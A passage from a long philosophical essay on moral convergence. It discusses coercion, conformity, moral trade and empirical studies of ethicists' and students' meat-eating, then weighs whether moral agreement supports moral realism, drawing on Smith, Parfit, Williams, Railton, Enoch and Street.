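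Forethought lists other moral changes that began with pressure or defeat. Many countries abolished slavery and the slave trade because Britain pushed them to, and Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing the Second World War.

Fear of the neighbours can make people act alike as effectively as fear of the government. People who voice unusual moral views risk disapproval, and others may be less willing to trade or cooperate with them. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In his account, each person has a threshold number of others who must speak out before she will.

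In a hypothetical village of a hundred people, everyone says that eating meat is wrong, but forty privately see nothing wrong with it. The first of the forty would admit this even if nobody else had, the second would admit it after one other person had, the third after two, and so on. Once the first villager speaks, all forty speak up in turn. But if the second villager needed to hear two people before speaking, the first would remain the only dissenter and the other thirty-nine would keep quiet. Before the first villager spoke, neither a visitor nor the dissenters themselves could have told the two versions of the village apart, and each dissenter may have thought she was the only one.

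According to Forethought, most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago. We can infer from this pretence which values their rulers expect other people to hold, but we can infer little about the rulers' own values.

### Common means to different ends

People can also behave alike because the same behaviour serves different goals. A society that cares above all about producing paperclips and one that cares above all about producing staples could have nearly identical laws. Both would probably forbid theft, since factories run badly when workers have to guard the wire, and both might send wire to whichever factory uses it best.

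The two societies might also share the judgement that theft is wrong. We could test this by asking about a theft that increases production. If the paperclip makers would approve of stealing wire from an idle factory and giving it to a busy one, they forbid theft as a policy but have no moral objection to it. If they would condemn the theft anyway, they have a moral view that no longer depends on paperclips, and the staple makers may share it. Even then, the two societies would disagree about whether to make the last ton of wire into paperclips or staples.

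People with different moral views often act in the same way. Some people think a good life consists of pleasant experiences, and others think it consists of getting what one wants. Both build hospitals, because illness is unpleasant and gets in the way of most plans. Forethought expects such agreement to weaken as people get better at producing exactly what they value. A life designed for as much pleasure as possible might be uniform bliss with hardly any desires, and people who value getting what one wants would see little good in that.

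### Bargains between people who disagree

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord compares people with different moral views to two children who would each prefer the other's packed lunch. If the children swap, both are better off by their own standards. *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, describes a vegetarian who sees no obligation to help poor people abroad and a donor to an anti-poverty charity who sees no point in vegetarianism. They agree that the vegetarian will start giving to the charity and the donor will stop eating meat. Each gives something up but thinks the world is better for the trade.

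The two people could make this trade only because they disagreed. If both had cared about both causes from the start, neither would have needed a bargain to act on them. Yet someone who saw only their bank statements and shopping lists might conclude that each of them cares about both animals and poverty.

Each party has to trust that the other will keep the bargain and would not have done the same thing without it. There is no point in paying someone to become vegetarian if he was about to do so anyway. This gives traders a reason to hide any real convergence, such as the donor starting to feel sorry for pigs, because revealing it might lose them the trade.

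Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a larger bargain between deep ecologists and animal welfarists. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if most wild habitats have to go. If the two sides fight for control of the future, each has a 50% chance of getting everything it wants, which it values at 100, and otherwise gets nothing, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. A settlement that removes most of the insects and keeps some of every species could be worth about 60 to each side.

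With these numbers, and ignoring the cost of the fight itself, each side does better by keeping the settlement as long as its chance of winning is below 60%. If the ecologists' chance rose to 70%, fighting would be worth 70 to them, and they would want better terms. Tomasik accepts that such bargains reflect power, and he thinks compromise makes sense for people who do not care at all about the other side's goals. The settlement is therefore a modus vivendi in Rawls's sense, even if the two sides run the same nature reserves together for centuries.

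Some values are harder to bargain over. Tomasik notes that when people hold something sacred, an offer of money can make them less willing to compromise, although they may compromise in return for something else they hold sacred. If D offered A money to tolerate one slaughterhouse, people in A would probably feel insulted. They might listen if D offered to end hunting instead of offering money.

### Whether people who would choose alike share values

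There is nevertheless a serious argument that people who act alike can share values on that basis alone:

1. A person's values are her dispositions to choose some things over others.
2. Two people who would choose alike in all circumstances have the same dispositions to choose.
3. So two people who would choose alike in all circumstances share the same values.

The argument relies on conduct, which is usually harder to fake than speech. Economists similarly infer people's preferences from their choices. If two people would make the same choice in every situation, it is hard to say how their values could differ.

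The argument is about every circumstance people could face, so it does not apply to A and D, who have so far faced only one, in which lentils are cheap. One test is to change the incentives while keeping everything that might matter morally the same. If meat becomes cheaper than lentils, slaughter hurts animals as much as before, but people in D go back to eating meat and people in A do not. We could also keep prices the same and change how much the animals suffer. People in A would respond to that change, if the reason they give is their real one, but people in D would have no reason to.

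Different changes would expose the other kinds of matching conduct.

| Why the conduct matches | Example | A change that could separate the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Mormons and other Americans after 1890 | The government stops enforcing its marriage laws |
| Fear of the neighbours | The forty silent villagers | A secret ballot on sausages |
| Common means | Paperclip makers and staple makers | A theft that would increase production |
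| Moral trade | The vegetarian and the donor | One of them stops keeping the bargain |
| Price | A and D | Meat becomes cheaper than lentils |

The results of such a test need interpreting. If the lentil crop failed, people in A might start eating meat too, but they would probably think they needed an excuse. People in D might stay off meat even when it is cheap, because nobody remembers how to cook it. Knowing whether they object when someone else eats it would help distinguish habit from moral conviction.

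The argument also has to exclude some circumstances. A woman in A would eat meat if she had grown up in D, but her present objection to slaughter is still real. So we have to ask what people would choose with the outlook they have now. But we can't decide which parts of her outlook to hold fixed without already having some idea of which parts are her values. Her dislike of the smell of frying bacon also affects her choices, and few people would call it a value.

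If we could solve that problem, matching A's choices in all circumstances would include matching them when nobody was watching. This would exclude a man in A who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but always does what his neighbours do. His actions might match theirs for his whole life, but he would eat the pig if he were alone with it on an island with plenty of fruit.

Choices also include how people vote in a secret ballot, what they teach their children and what they write in a diary. A man who matched people in A in all of these would condemn slaughter in private, feel bound to protect pigs even when it was against his own interests, and bring up his children to do the same. It would be very odd to say that he saw nothing wrong with killing pigs. So the argument is plausible if the match is complete, but people whose actions match completely will almost always share verdicts too. They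 may still disagree about reasons, like the two sisters who hold rival theories but both refuse to kill in every possible case.

### When conformity becomes conviction

Forethought thinks that pressure to conform outwardly often changes what people believe, at least eventually. This could happen in D even if the only pressure is the price of food. Children who have never seen an animal slaughtered may find the idea shocking. Adults may also become more willing to listen to the case against meat once accepting it would no longer require them to change what they eat.

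That last change might even improve their judgement. Cheap lentils put D's cattle farmers out of business, so the farmers no longer have a financial interest that disqualifies their opinion of slaughter as a considered judgement. But the lentils may have introduced a new bias, since people who have already given up meat to save money would like to believe that giving it up was virtuous.

We could follow the change by repeating the test. Suppose that in the first year, people in D go back to meat as soon as it costs less than lentils. After thirty years, they do so only if it costs half as much. After sixty, they refuse it at any ordinary price and complain when tourists bring ham. Habit could explain the thirty-year result, but the complaints are hard to explain unless people in D have come to disapprove of eating meat.

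The line between convergence and trade may not be sharp either. Suppose D had given up meat because A agreed to pay for its schools. Over the years, people in D see that the arrangement works and that their neighbours sincerely care about pigs, and this may influence their own moral views. If A stopped paying, some people in D might go back to eating meat at once, while others might eat it only at weddings or not at all. A single person could be in between, willing to abstain for half the original payment but not for nothing. She is still trading, but she now abstains partly for the animals' sake, and she may not know how much that reason matters to her until the payments stop.

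### Judgement without action

People can also share a judgement and fail to act on it. How often this could happen depends partly on whether moral judgements inherently motivate people.

Internalists think that moral judgements motivate the people who make them. On their view, if a woman judges that stealing is wrong, she will, other things being equal, be more reluctant to steal than she would otherwise have been. Externalists think she could sincerely make that judgement and be no more reluctant.

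Internalists and externalists agree that people sometimes act against their judgements. A man who thinks it wrong to eat pigs but orders bacon after hesitating is consistent with internalism, because his judgement had some influence on him. A man who says that eating pigs is wrong but feels no reluctance to eat them is harder for internalists to explain. An externalist can accept that he believes what he says. An internalist will probably say that he does not really make the judgement, or that something such as depression has stopped it from having its usual effect.

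If externalism is true, a whole society could agree that slaughter is wrong and still eat meat without any reluctance, whereas if internalism is true, people who share that judgement also share some motivation to act on it, though perhaps not enough to change what they eat. Forethought adds that if moral beliefs do motivate people, they may prefer not to acquire beliefs that would make them act against their own interests. It suggests that something like this may explain people's reluctance to hear lectures about donating to charity.

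### What ethicists do

Professional ethicists are a natural group to check for a gap between judgement and action, since they spend much of their time on moral questions. In 2009, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed professors in five US states. They reported the results in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), a draft of the paper they published as *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). Of the 980 professors they contacted, 573 replied: 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. Respondents first rated various kinds of conduct on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", then answered questions about their own behaviour.

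| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Reported eating none at all | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Rated regularly giving blood as good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but the difference in what the two groups had eaten the evening before was too small to be statistically reliable. The question about the last evening meal is probably more trustworthy than the one about general habits. Of the respondents who said they ate mammals at one meal a week, 21% had done so the previous evening, but if their reports were accurate, the figure should have been no more than about 14%, or one evening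 in seven. Schwitzgebel and Rust concluded that ethicists did not behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any of the eight issues they studied, which also included voting, charity and answering students' emails.

Respondents' judgements about meat were related to what they ate. Among all respondents, 27% of those who rated eating mammals as bad had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 47% of the rest, a difference of 20 percentage points. Ethicists were 41 points more likely than professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, so we should expect the two groups' rates of eating them to differ by about 41% of those 20 points, or 8 points, which was the actual difference. Because the link between judgement and conduct was weak, even a large disagreement about meat had little effect on what each group ate.

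We can't tell from these figures whether the professors' moral judgements or their habits came first. Schwitzgebel and Rust consider whether reflective people adjust their judgements to fit what they already do. If so, a professor might object morally to beef because they dislike it. But if that were the main effect of studying ethics, we would not expect ethicists to condemn eating meat so much more often than other professors while eating about as much of it.

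Two later studies replicated the 2014 paper. In one, set in German-speaking countries, Schönegger and Wagner (2019) again found that ethicists behaved no better in general. Vegetarianism was an exception, as ethicists there took a stricter view of eating meat and also reported eating less of it.

In mainland China, Hou, Ding and Yu (2022) found that only 5 of their 368 respondents rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, yet ethicists reported eating 5.2 meals containing meat a week and professors outside philosophy reported 6.6. Ethicists' ratings were slightly closer to neutral, while the other professors' were slightly more favourable to meat. Paying an academic society's membership fees was rated as morally good by 71% of professors outside philosophy and 55% of ethicists, but 76% of ethicists had paid them, compared with only 44% of the other professors. Just 8% of the professors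 contacted took part, so these figures may not be typical of Chinese professors. They do suggest that how people act can be a poor guide to whether they judge the action good or bad.

### Whether ethics classes change what students eat

Surveys of professors cannot show whether moral arguments change behaviour, because people who become ethicists may have been different from the start. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) describes an experiment with students. Cokelet and Singer predicted that students who studied the ethics of meat would buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable difference.

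The experiment involved 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering of farmed animals. They discussed it for fifty minutes and could also watch a short film. The other half did the same with an article by Singer about giving to charity. The researchers could not assign students to the groups entirely at random.

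In an anonymous questionnaire afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained the campus food receipts of 495 students and looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, to exclude small snacks and drinks. Before the class, 52% of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, 45% did in the meat group and still 52% in the charity group. Hardly anyone seems to have become a vegetarian, so the change probably came from many students eating slightly less meat.

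A second measure showed no effect. The researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. In each group, 10% of the students who used them chose a vegetarian or vegan meal. Only a third of the students used their vouchers, so this test could easily have missed a small effect.

The class seems to have changed both opinions and purchases, but not necessarily in the same students. The correlation between believing that factory-farmed meat was unethical and buying meat was only −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students may have changed their habits without changing their beliefs. A student might have found ham less appealing after the film, or noticed that her teacher, like everyone who taught the meat sections, was a vegetarian and seemed normal.

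In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), the same researchers repeated the experiment with 730 students. This time all the students read and discussed Rachels, most of the teachers ate meat, and only half the discussion groups watched the film, which contained footage of factory farms. The researchers compared these students' receipts with those of students who were not taking the classes.

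| | With film | Without film | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, before and after | 35%, 51% | 37%, 56% | Not asked |
| Pledged to avoid it for 24 hours | 36% | 41% | Not asked |
| Purchases containing meat, before and after | 30%, 21% | 30%, 25% | 31%, 30% |

The film did not make students any more likely to condemn meat, but those who watched it seem to have cut their meat purchases more than those who did not. Usable receipts came from only 113 of the 730 students, so this difference could be due to chance. Again, students who thought eating meat was unethical still bought it. Meat was in 20% of their purchases, compared with 26% for the other students.

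People can reduce their meat-eating for other reasons as well. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment at Occidental College in which economics students learnt how meat affects the climate and their health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases. Records of more than 100,000 meals over three years showed a fall of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal, although the effect had seemed to wear off during the first year. In one experiment in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025), 73% of the British students who watched a video about the environment chose a vegetarian or vegan meal, compared with 29% of a control group, though that was a single meal. Someone's receipts would look much the same whether they gave up burgers out of concern for the climate or for cows.

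Other results are less encouraging. *Effectiveness of a theory informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* found that a documentary did not reduce the amount of meat people reported eating when researchers minimised the temptation to give a socially desirable answer. Participants in other studies of self-reported diets may therefore have exaggerated how much they changed. The Riverside and Occidental results avoid this problem because they come from receipts.

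A student who condemns meat and then buys a burger raises a difficulty for the view that values are dispositions to choose. At the counter, she chooses as people in D would if meat were cheap, but some of her other choices may fit her judgement better. In the second Riverside experiment, 39% of the students pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and most of those who reported pledging said that they had kept the pledge. These pledges are ambiguous evidence of each student's values, because the share who pledged ranged from 5% to 79% between discussion groups. In one group, a student announced that she would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. Better evidence would come from choices that students make alone, such as whether they would vote to close factory farms or take a pill that removed their taste for meat. A student who would do both has a good deal in common with people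 in A, even though she buys more meat than anyone in D.

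## What moral convergence would show about moral truth

Suppose every community on Earth came to condemn killing animals for food. Moral realists might conclude that people had discovered a truth that holds whatever anyone thinks or feels. Their opponents might reply that people came to agree because alternatives to meat had become cheap. Some philosophers also take lasting disagreement about questions like meat as evidence that there is no moral truth to discover. How much either result would show depends on what a theory of moral truth requires people to agree on, and on why they agree or disagree.

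### What different theories need people to agree on

Michael Smith's theory requires agreement in desires. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that something is desirable only if everyone would want it for its own sake after deliberating perfectly. Sobel (1999) sets out what this involves in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*. Perfect deliberators have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, reason correctly about means and ends, and imagine their options adequately. They are not depressed or apathetic, and they want their desires to fit together. None of these conditions requires them to want anything in particular. If one did, they would agree by definition.

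Smith allowed for differences in taste. He prefers beer and a friend may prefer wine, but both can want to go to the wine bar in any situation where they like wine. Sobel uses an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show how ideals differ from tastes. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in any situation where he likes it, whereas he opposes cruelty even in a situation where he would want to be cruel. Smith therefore needs perfect deliberators to agree about which preferences are matters of taste, and to share all their ideals. People in community D treat eating meat as a matter of taste, while people in A want to refuse it even if they come to crave it. If perfect deliberation would not remove that difference, A and D fail Smith's test.

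Smith thought that desires were arbitrary if other perfect deliberators would not share them, and that arbitrary desires could not give anyone a reason to act. Sobel replies that Smith was assuming what he needed to show, since many philosophers, following David Hume, think that such desires do give people reasons. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith regards his original route to the theory as a dead end and tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent.

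Derek Parfit wanted agreement in beliefs about what people have reason to do, want or believe, which he called normative beliefs. An outline of the relevant chapter, *Derek Parfit, On What Matters. Vol. 2. Ch 34, “Agreement”* (2013), gives his conditions. He claimed that we would have similar normative beliefs if everyone

- knew all the relevant non-normative facts;
- used the same normative concepts;
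- understood the relevant arguments and reflected on them carefully;
- was free of any distorting influence.

Parfit meant that nearly everyone would have sufficiently similar beliefs, which leaves room for a few mistakes. A distorting influence has to be a fault in how someone reached a belief, because the claim would be trivial if having the wrong belief counted as a distortion. According to the outline, Parfit may not have kept to this restriction, since he counted people's commitment to their existing beliefs as a distortion. A woman in D who has heard every argument against slaughter and still permits it may be stubborn, or may have found the arguments unconvincing.

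Parfit was an intuitionist, so he thought that people could recognise some normative truths by thinking about them. He could accept that people start with conflicting intuitions, just as they sometimes have conflicting visual experiences. It would be a more serious problem for his view if people still found contradictory claims self-evident after ideal reflection, since they would then have little reason to trust that they could recognise normative truths in this way.

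His main example of existing agreement was that suffering is in itself bad for the person who suffers. He thought the Stoics and others who denied this were using words differently or had been misled by their theories. But the outline suggests the claim may be true by definition, if "suffering" just means having very bad experiences. The agreement would then reflect what the word means and would not be evidence that people can recognise moral truths.

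Bernard Williams cared less about how much people agreed than about why. He thought the way things are might explain agreement in science, but he doubted that it could in ethics. So even if people shared every intuition, judgement and habit, their agreement might not be the kind he was looking for. Hassan supports him with a point from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Biologists who disagree usually agree about which experiment would settle the question, while people who disagree about morality also disagree about how much their thought experiments and analogies are worth.

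The contrast may be less sharp than Williams thought. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, points out that some creationists reject the scientific method, and that physicists all agree about method partly because we don't count such people as physicists. Passing Williams's test also might not establish realism. Golub, in *Expressivism and realist explanations*, argues that expressivists, who think moral judgements express attitudes, can accept the same explanations of convergence as realists.

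A subject passes Crispin Wright's test of Cognitive Command if people can disagree about it only when at least one of them has some cognitive shortcoming, such as faulty reasoning or missing evidence. Arithmetic seems to pass, and humour probably does not. Morality could pass even if people disagreed about slaughter for ever, provided that at least one of them always had such a shortcoming.

Peter Railton's naturalism requires even less agreement. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he identified what is morally right, roughly, with what would be rational from a social point of view that counts everyone's interests equally. Societies that neglect some people's interests tend to face discontent, which may gradually push their rules in the right direction. Railton therefore expected societies to tend to change in this way, but could accept that individuals would go on disagreeing. This tendency might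 not do much for pigs, which cannot organise to protest against their treatment.

| Theory | What has to agree | Whether differing intuitions count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Smith (1994) | The desires of perfect deliberators | Only if they lead to different desires after perfect deliberation |
| Parfit | The normative beliefs of nearly everyone under ideal conditions | Only if they persist as conflicting beliefs |
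| Williams | Any outlook, if the way things are explains the agreement | Not in themselves |
| Wright | Nothing, but every disagreement must involve a cognitive shortcoming | Only if they cause disagreements in which nobody is at fault |
| Railton | The general direction in which societies' rules change | No |

None of the five requires people to share their initial intuitions. A and B, who both condemn slaughter because animals suffer, could meet Parfit's standard for convergence if their judgement survived ideal reflection. Smith would also ask whether, after that reflection, they would want the same things, for example whether both would want to save a pig that could not suffer.

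### The argument from disagreement

Many philosophers who reject realism use a version of this argument:

1. If moral realism is true, informed and rational people would converge in their moral judgements.
2. They would not converge.
3. So moral realism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a realist has to reject one of them. Smith and Parfit reject the second. They can explain much present disagreement by ignorance, confusion and self-interest, none of which would affect people under ideal conditions. Enoch gives the example of Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries should give most of their money to famine relief. If Singer is right, it is easy to explain why most people disagree with him, because if they agreed they would have to either give away their savings or think less of themselves. Few people have so much at stake in whether a theorem is true, which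 may be why mathematicians disagree less. Parfit added that people have pursued ethics without religious constraints for only a short time, so it is too early to give up hope of agreement.

Explanations of this kind have limits. Enoch, a realist, thinks it very unlikely that getting the non-moral facts right would end all moral disagreement. A Nazi who learnt about the physiology of pain would not necessarily start to care about human rights. Moral philosophers also still disagree after years of reflection. A realist could reply that they have not yet reached reflective equilibrium, but *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a dissertation, argues that reflective equilibrium probably does not produce the necessary convergence. Simulations by Baumgaertner and Lassiter and by Freivogel give this some support. The dissertation adds that if the method produced agreement only under idealised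 conditions, it would not give real people the access to moral truth that these realists want to defend.

Antirealists often support the second premise with cases in which two careful, intelligent people disagree and neither seems to be at fault. Enoch compares these with a case in which Joan and John do the same long calculation very carefully and get different results. We conclude that one of them made a mistake, even if we can't find it, because we already believe that the calculation has only one right answer. A realist can draw the same conclusion about two people who disagree over whether to criminalise a drug. Someone who infers that neither is at fault must already doubt that the question has only one right answer.

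This is a good defence for someone who already has reasons to be a realist. It is less help to someone undecided, and Enoch accepts that for them an apparently faultless disagreement is some evidence against realism. We also have a long record of people checking each other's arithmetic and finding the mistake, but no comparable record for disputes about meat.

McGrath, in *Moral Realism without Convergence*, rejects the first premise. Prominent realists have accepted it, but she argues that we have no reason to believe it and that realists are committed only to trivial claims about convergence. One such claim is that people who knew every truth, including the moral ones, would agree. But if "informed" covers only non-moral facts, realism does not imply that informed people will find the moral truth. In the same way, there is a fact about how many hairs Julius Caesar had when he died, yet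 rational historians with all the surviving evidence could disagree about the number forever. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends a similar view, which it calls divergentism. It holds that moral claims can be true, that their truth is not relative to a culture or a person, and that people may still disagree deeply about them. Wright once defended such a view himself.

A realist who rejects the first premise may have to accept that we cannot know some moral truths. If we could know none of them, realism would be what the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau called "a logically coherent position that contains about zero appeal". But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, realists need only claim that people can know some moral truths in favourable circumstances. For example, people could all know that pain is bad and still disagree permanently about slaughter.

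Disagreement might still deprive people of knowledge about slaughter itself. In another paper, McGrath argues that your belief is not knowledge if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. So the man in A might have a true belief about pigs that isn't knowledge, because the woman in D has thought about the question as carefully as he has.

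Enoch distinguishes ten arguments from disagreement against moral realism, and suspects that their conclusion seems plausible partly because people confuse them with one another. Some are bad arguments, such as the one that infers from the ancient Greeks' acceptance of slavery that there is no moral truth about it, since the Greeks may have been wrong. Others point to a real problem that would exist even if everyone agreed, such as how anyone could know moral truths if they are not natural facts. He thinks the argument has some force when it is about what explains the disagreement, because people's moral opinions do seem to reflect how they live. If people do not agree, realists also cannot cite agreement as evidence for their view.

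Enoch also warns that the argument may defeat itself. Philosophers disagree about moral realism at least as persistently as other people disagree about eating meat. Anyone who thinks such disagreement shows there is no truth of the matter would have to say the same about moral realism, including their own view of it.

### Whether people who never agree can mean the same thing by "right"

Rejecting the first premise also raises a problem about language. If people in A and D would never agree about which killings are wrong, they may be using "wrong" for different properties. People in A could then be right to call slaughter "wrong" and people in D right to call it "not wrong", just as an American and an Englishman can both be right when they disagree about whether a match was "football".

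Richard Boyd, a moral realist, thought that a moral word refers to the property that causally regulates how people use it, much as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew any chemistry. On this view, two communities can apply "good" to different things, make many mistakes, and still be talking about the same property.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected with a story about a planet called Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use "right" to guide their actions, as we do. But in the story, our use of the word is regulated by whether an act maximises happiness, and theirs by whether it conforms to certain duties. Boyd's theory then implies that our word and theirs refer to different properties. Yet if we argued with the inhabitants about whether it was right to push the stranger off the footbridge, we would seem to disagree with them, not just to use the word differently.

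In *Normative realism* (2013), Laura and François Schroeter ask whether realists can explain how people refer to the same property without assuming that those people would agree under ideal conditions. After considering Boyd's theory and ways of developing it, they conclude that this is harder than many realists have supposed. In *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, they also argue against the proposal that two words refer to the same property if they guide action in the same way, although that proposal would give the right result on Moral Twin Earth.

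Realists have other replies. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that realists who reduce moral properties to other kinds of property can borrow from expressivists to avoid saying that both sides are correct. But he thinks this leaves only an unimportant difference between these realists and expressivists, which many realists would find hard to accept. Timothy Williamson suggests that one community's moral words may pick out a more natural property than the other's. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) replies that the underlying problem is about action, not truth or reference. People in D could admit that A's word "wrong" picks out the more natural property and still wonder what to do with the pig.

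So convergence is useful to realists even if moral truth does not guarantee it. If people in A and D would eventually apply "wrong" to the same acts, we would have much less reason to suspect that they had been talking about different things.

### Whether agreement would be evidence for realism

Some realists argue that people have in fact converged, and that moral truth is the best explanation. Michael Huemer cites the worldwide decline of slavery and torture and the spread of democracy and votes for women. He says that antirealists "can't have it both ways", because if divergence would be evidence against realism, convergence must be evidence for it. Hassan rejects this symmetry because people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to truth.

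Huemer is right that convergence is evidence for realism, but it may support realism much less than divergence would undermine it. Suppose we start out thinking realism is as likely to be true as false. We expect convergence with a probability of 90% if realism is true, and 80% if it is false, because trade and conformity would probably make people agree anyway. Finding convergence would then raise the probability of realism from 50% to only about 53%, while finding none would lower it to about 33%.

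Hassan gives several reasons to expect convergence even if realism is false. Listeners may respond to a speaker's skill or appearance instead of the argument. In one experiment, young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer if it came from an attractive woman. People may also care more about having a common rule than about which rule it is, like footballers who will wear either red or blue as long as the whole team wears the same colour. Rulers can reward agreement or punish dissent. Non-Muslims in early Islamic states had to pay a special tax, which gave them an incentive to convert. In the tenth century, adopting Christianity helped the Danes keep their independence when Germany threatened them.

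Huemer replies that such causes could explain single changes, but it would be a large coincidence if unrelated pressures had pushed so many societies in the same direction. Hassan answers that a single non-rational cause could operate everywhere. For instance, Shaun Nichols thinks that norms which fit our emotions are more likely to survive. Friedrich Nietzsche thought that weak and resentful people promoted equality to protect themselves from the strong, and Hassan points out that this motive could exist in any society with a hierarchy.

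Hassan concludes that the mere possibility of such explanations undermines the realist's argument. That is too strong because, as Enoch says of explanatory arguments in general, only an actual better explanation defeats them. Nichols himself complains that there are too many good stories about the origins of our norms and too little historical evidence to choose between them. Huemer has a similar problem, since he would have to show that people gave up slavery because of the arguments against it.

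David Brink claims that when informed reflection has changed people's attitudes to practices like slavery, it has almost always moved them from approval to disapproval. If historians could confirm this, it would support moral realism more than the end of slavery does by itself, because it concerns people who changed their minds by thinking.

### Evolution as a common cause

Sharon Street, an American philosopher, argues that evolution explains much of our agreement on basic evaluative matters better than moral truths do. People almost everywhere think they have reason to care for their children. Ancestors who felt this way raised more children than those who did not, and their descendants inherited the tendency.

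In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street asked realists how evolution's influence on our moral attitudes is related to the moral truths they believe in. If the two are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have given us attitudes that match those truths. A realist could say instead that evolution favoured people who recognised moral truths. Street thought this was a poor scientific explanation, because feeling obliged to feed one's children helps them survive whether or not the obligation is real, so moral truths aren't needed to explain why people feel it.

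If Street is right, the fact that billions of people share an intuition may add little to the evidence from one person who has it, because they inherited it from common ancestors. Relying on their agreement would be like Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of buying several copies of the same morning paper to check that a story is true.

Her argument is harder to apply to judgements that natural selection would not obviously favour. Singer thinks moral concern has long been widening from one's own group to everyone, and doubts that this is an accident. Concern for pigs does not help anyone raise more children, and people in B reached it by argument, without any revulsion at slaughter. But their argument began from the intuition that suffering is bad, which they share with people in A and which evolution may well have produced.

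### Independent starting points

Agreement is better evidence when people reach it independently. Suppose we think at first that slaughter is as likely to be wrong as not, and that each community has a probability p of judging correctly. If n communities judge independently and all agree, the probability that they are right is

pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ).

With p = 0.7, this probability is 70% for one community, 84% for two and 93% for three. If the second community copied the first, the probability stays at 70%. If there was a 50% chance that the second copied the first, their agreement raises the probability to about 75%.

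Independent agreement is evidence of truth only if people have some ability to find the truth. If each community's chance of being right, p, is 0.5, the probability that their shared view is true remains 50% however many communities agree. If p is below 0.5, more agreement makes it more likely that they are all wrong. Street's challenge is that realists have no good reason to think that p is above 0.5.

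If two communities chose their verdicts by tossing coins, they would agree on all of 20 yes/no questions only about once in a million times. Chance would therefore be a very poor explanation for two communities agreeing on all 20. A common cause might still be a good one, so realists need to rule out common causes other than the truth.

If people in A and a neighbouring village both feel revulsion at slaughter and condemn it, the same inherited feeling may explain both judgements. People in B also condemn slaughter, but they never had that feeling, so it cannot explain their judgement. In this respect, agreement in judgement between people with different intuitions is better evidence of moral truth than agreement at every level between people with a common origin.

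But differing intuitions are valuable here only as a sign of independence. Suppose a community E had developed both the revulsion and the judgement without any contact with A. Agreement between A and E could be stronger evidence than agreement between A and B, because two communities would have had the intuition independently. If moral intuitions are evidence, as Huemer thinks, then the fact that people in B can watch a slaughter and notice nothing wrong counts slightly against A's judgement, just as a report of an accident is weakened if a second witness was looking at the same street and did not see it.

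Even E would share A's evolutionary history. To find agreement that Street's explanation of the intuition about suffering doesn't cover, we might need the opinion of a species that evolved separately, under different pressures. Forethought's doubt about whether aliens would converge with humans therefore matters for moral truth as well as for forecasts.

The strongest doubt about A and B is that they may have reasoned alike because they learnt to reason in the same way. Both communities might have read the same philosophers or share a liking for simple principles. Freivogel's simulated agents became somewhat more similar as they reflected, apparently because they all favoured simple theories, even though the model contained no moral truth for them to find. A shared vocabulary can have a similar effect. A word like "cruel" both describes an act and condemns it, so two communities that inherited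 the word already agree on part of the answer.

Agreement can be good evidence even when people reached it by the same method. If two people do a calculation separately and get the same answer, that is a good reason to trust it, even though they have usually learnt the same arithmetic. But we can test a method of arithmetic on sums whose answers we know, whereas any test of a method of moral reasoning relies on moral judgements that someone may dispute.

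We can look for agreement between people whose methods and interests differ. If people who compare cases reach the same verdict as people who build theories, a shared liking for simple theories is a less likely explanation for their agreement. If D's cattle farmers had come to condemn slaughter while they still made a living from it, that would also be informative, because self-interest could not explain their opinion.

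The judgement that slaughter is wrong may also be better supported than any explanation of why it is wrong. Baumann points out a related problem for realists, which is that the verdicts Parfit's three theories share cannot show which theory gives the true explanation. Similarly, if people in A and C had condemned slaughter independently, their agreement could be evidence that it is wrong, but it would not show whether the reason is the animal's suffering or the butcher's callousness.

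## When the values of a future count as convergent

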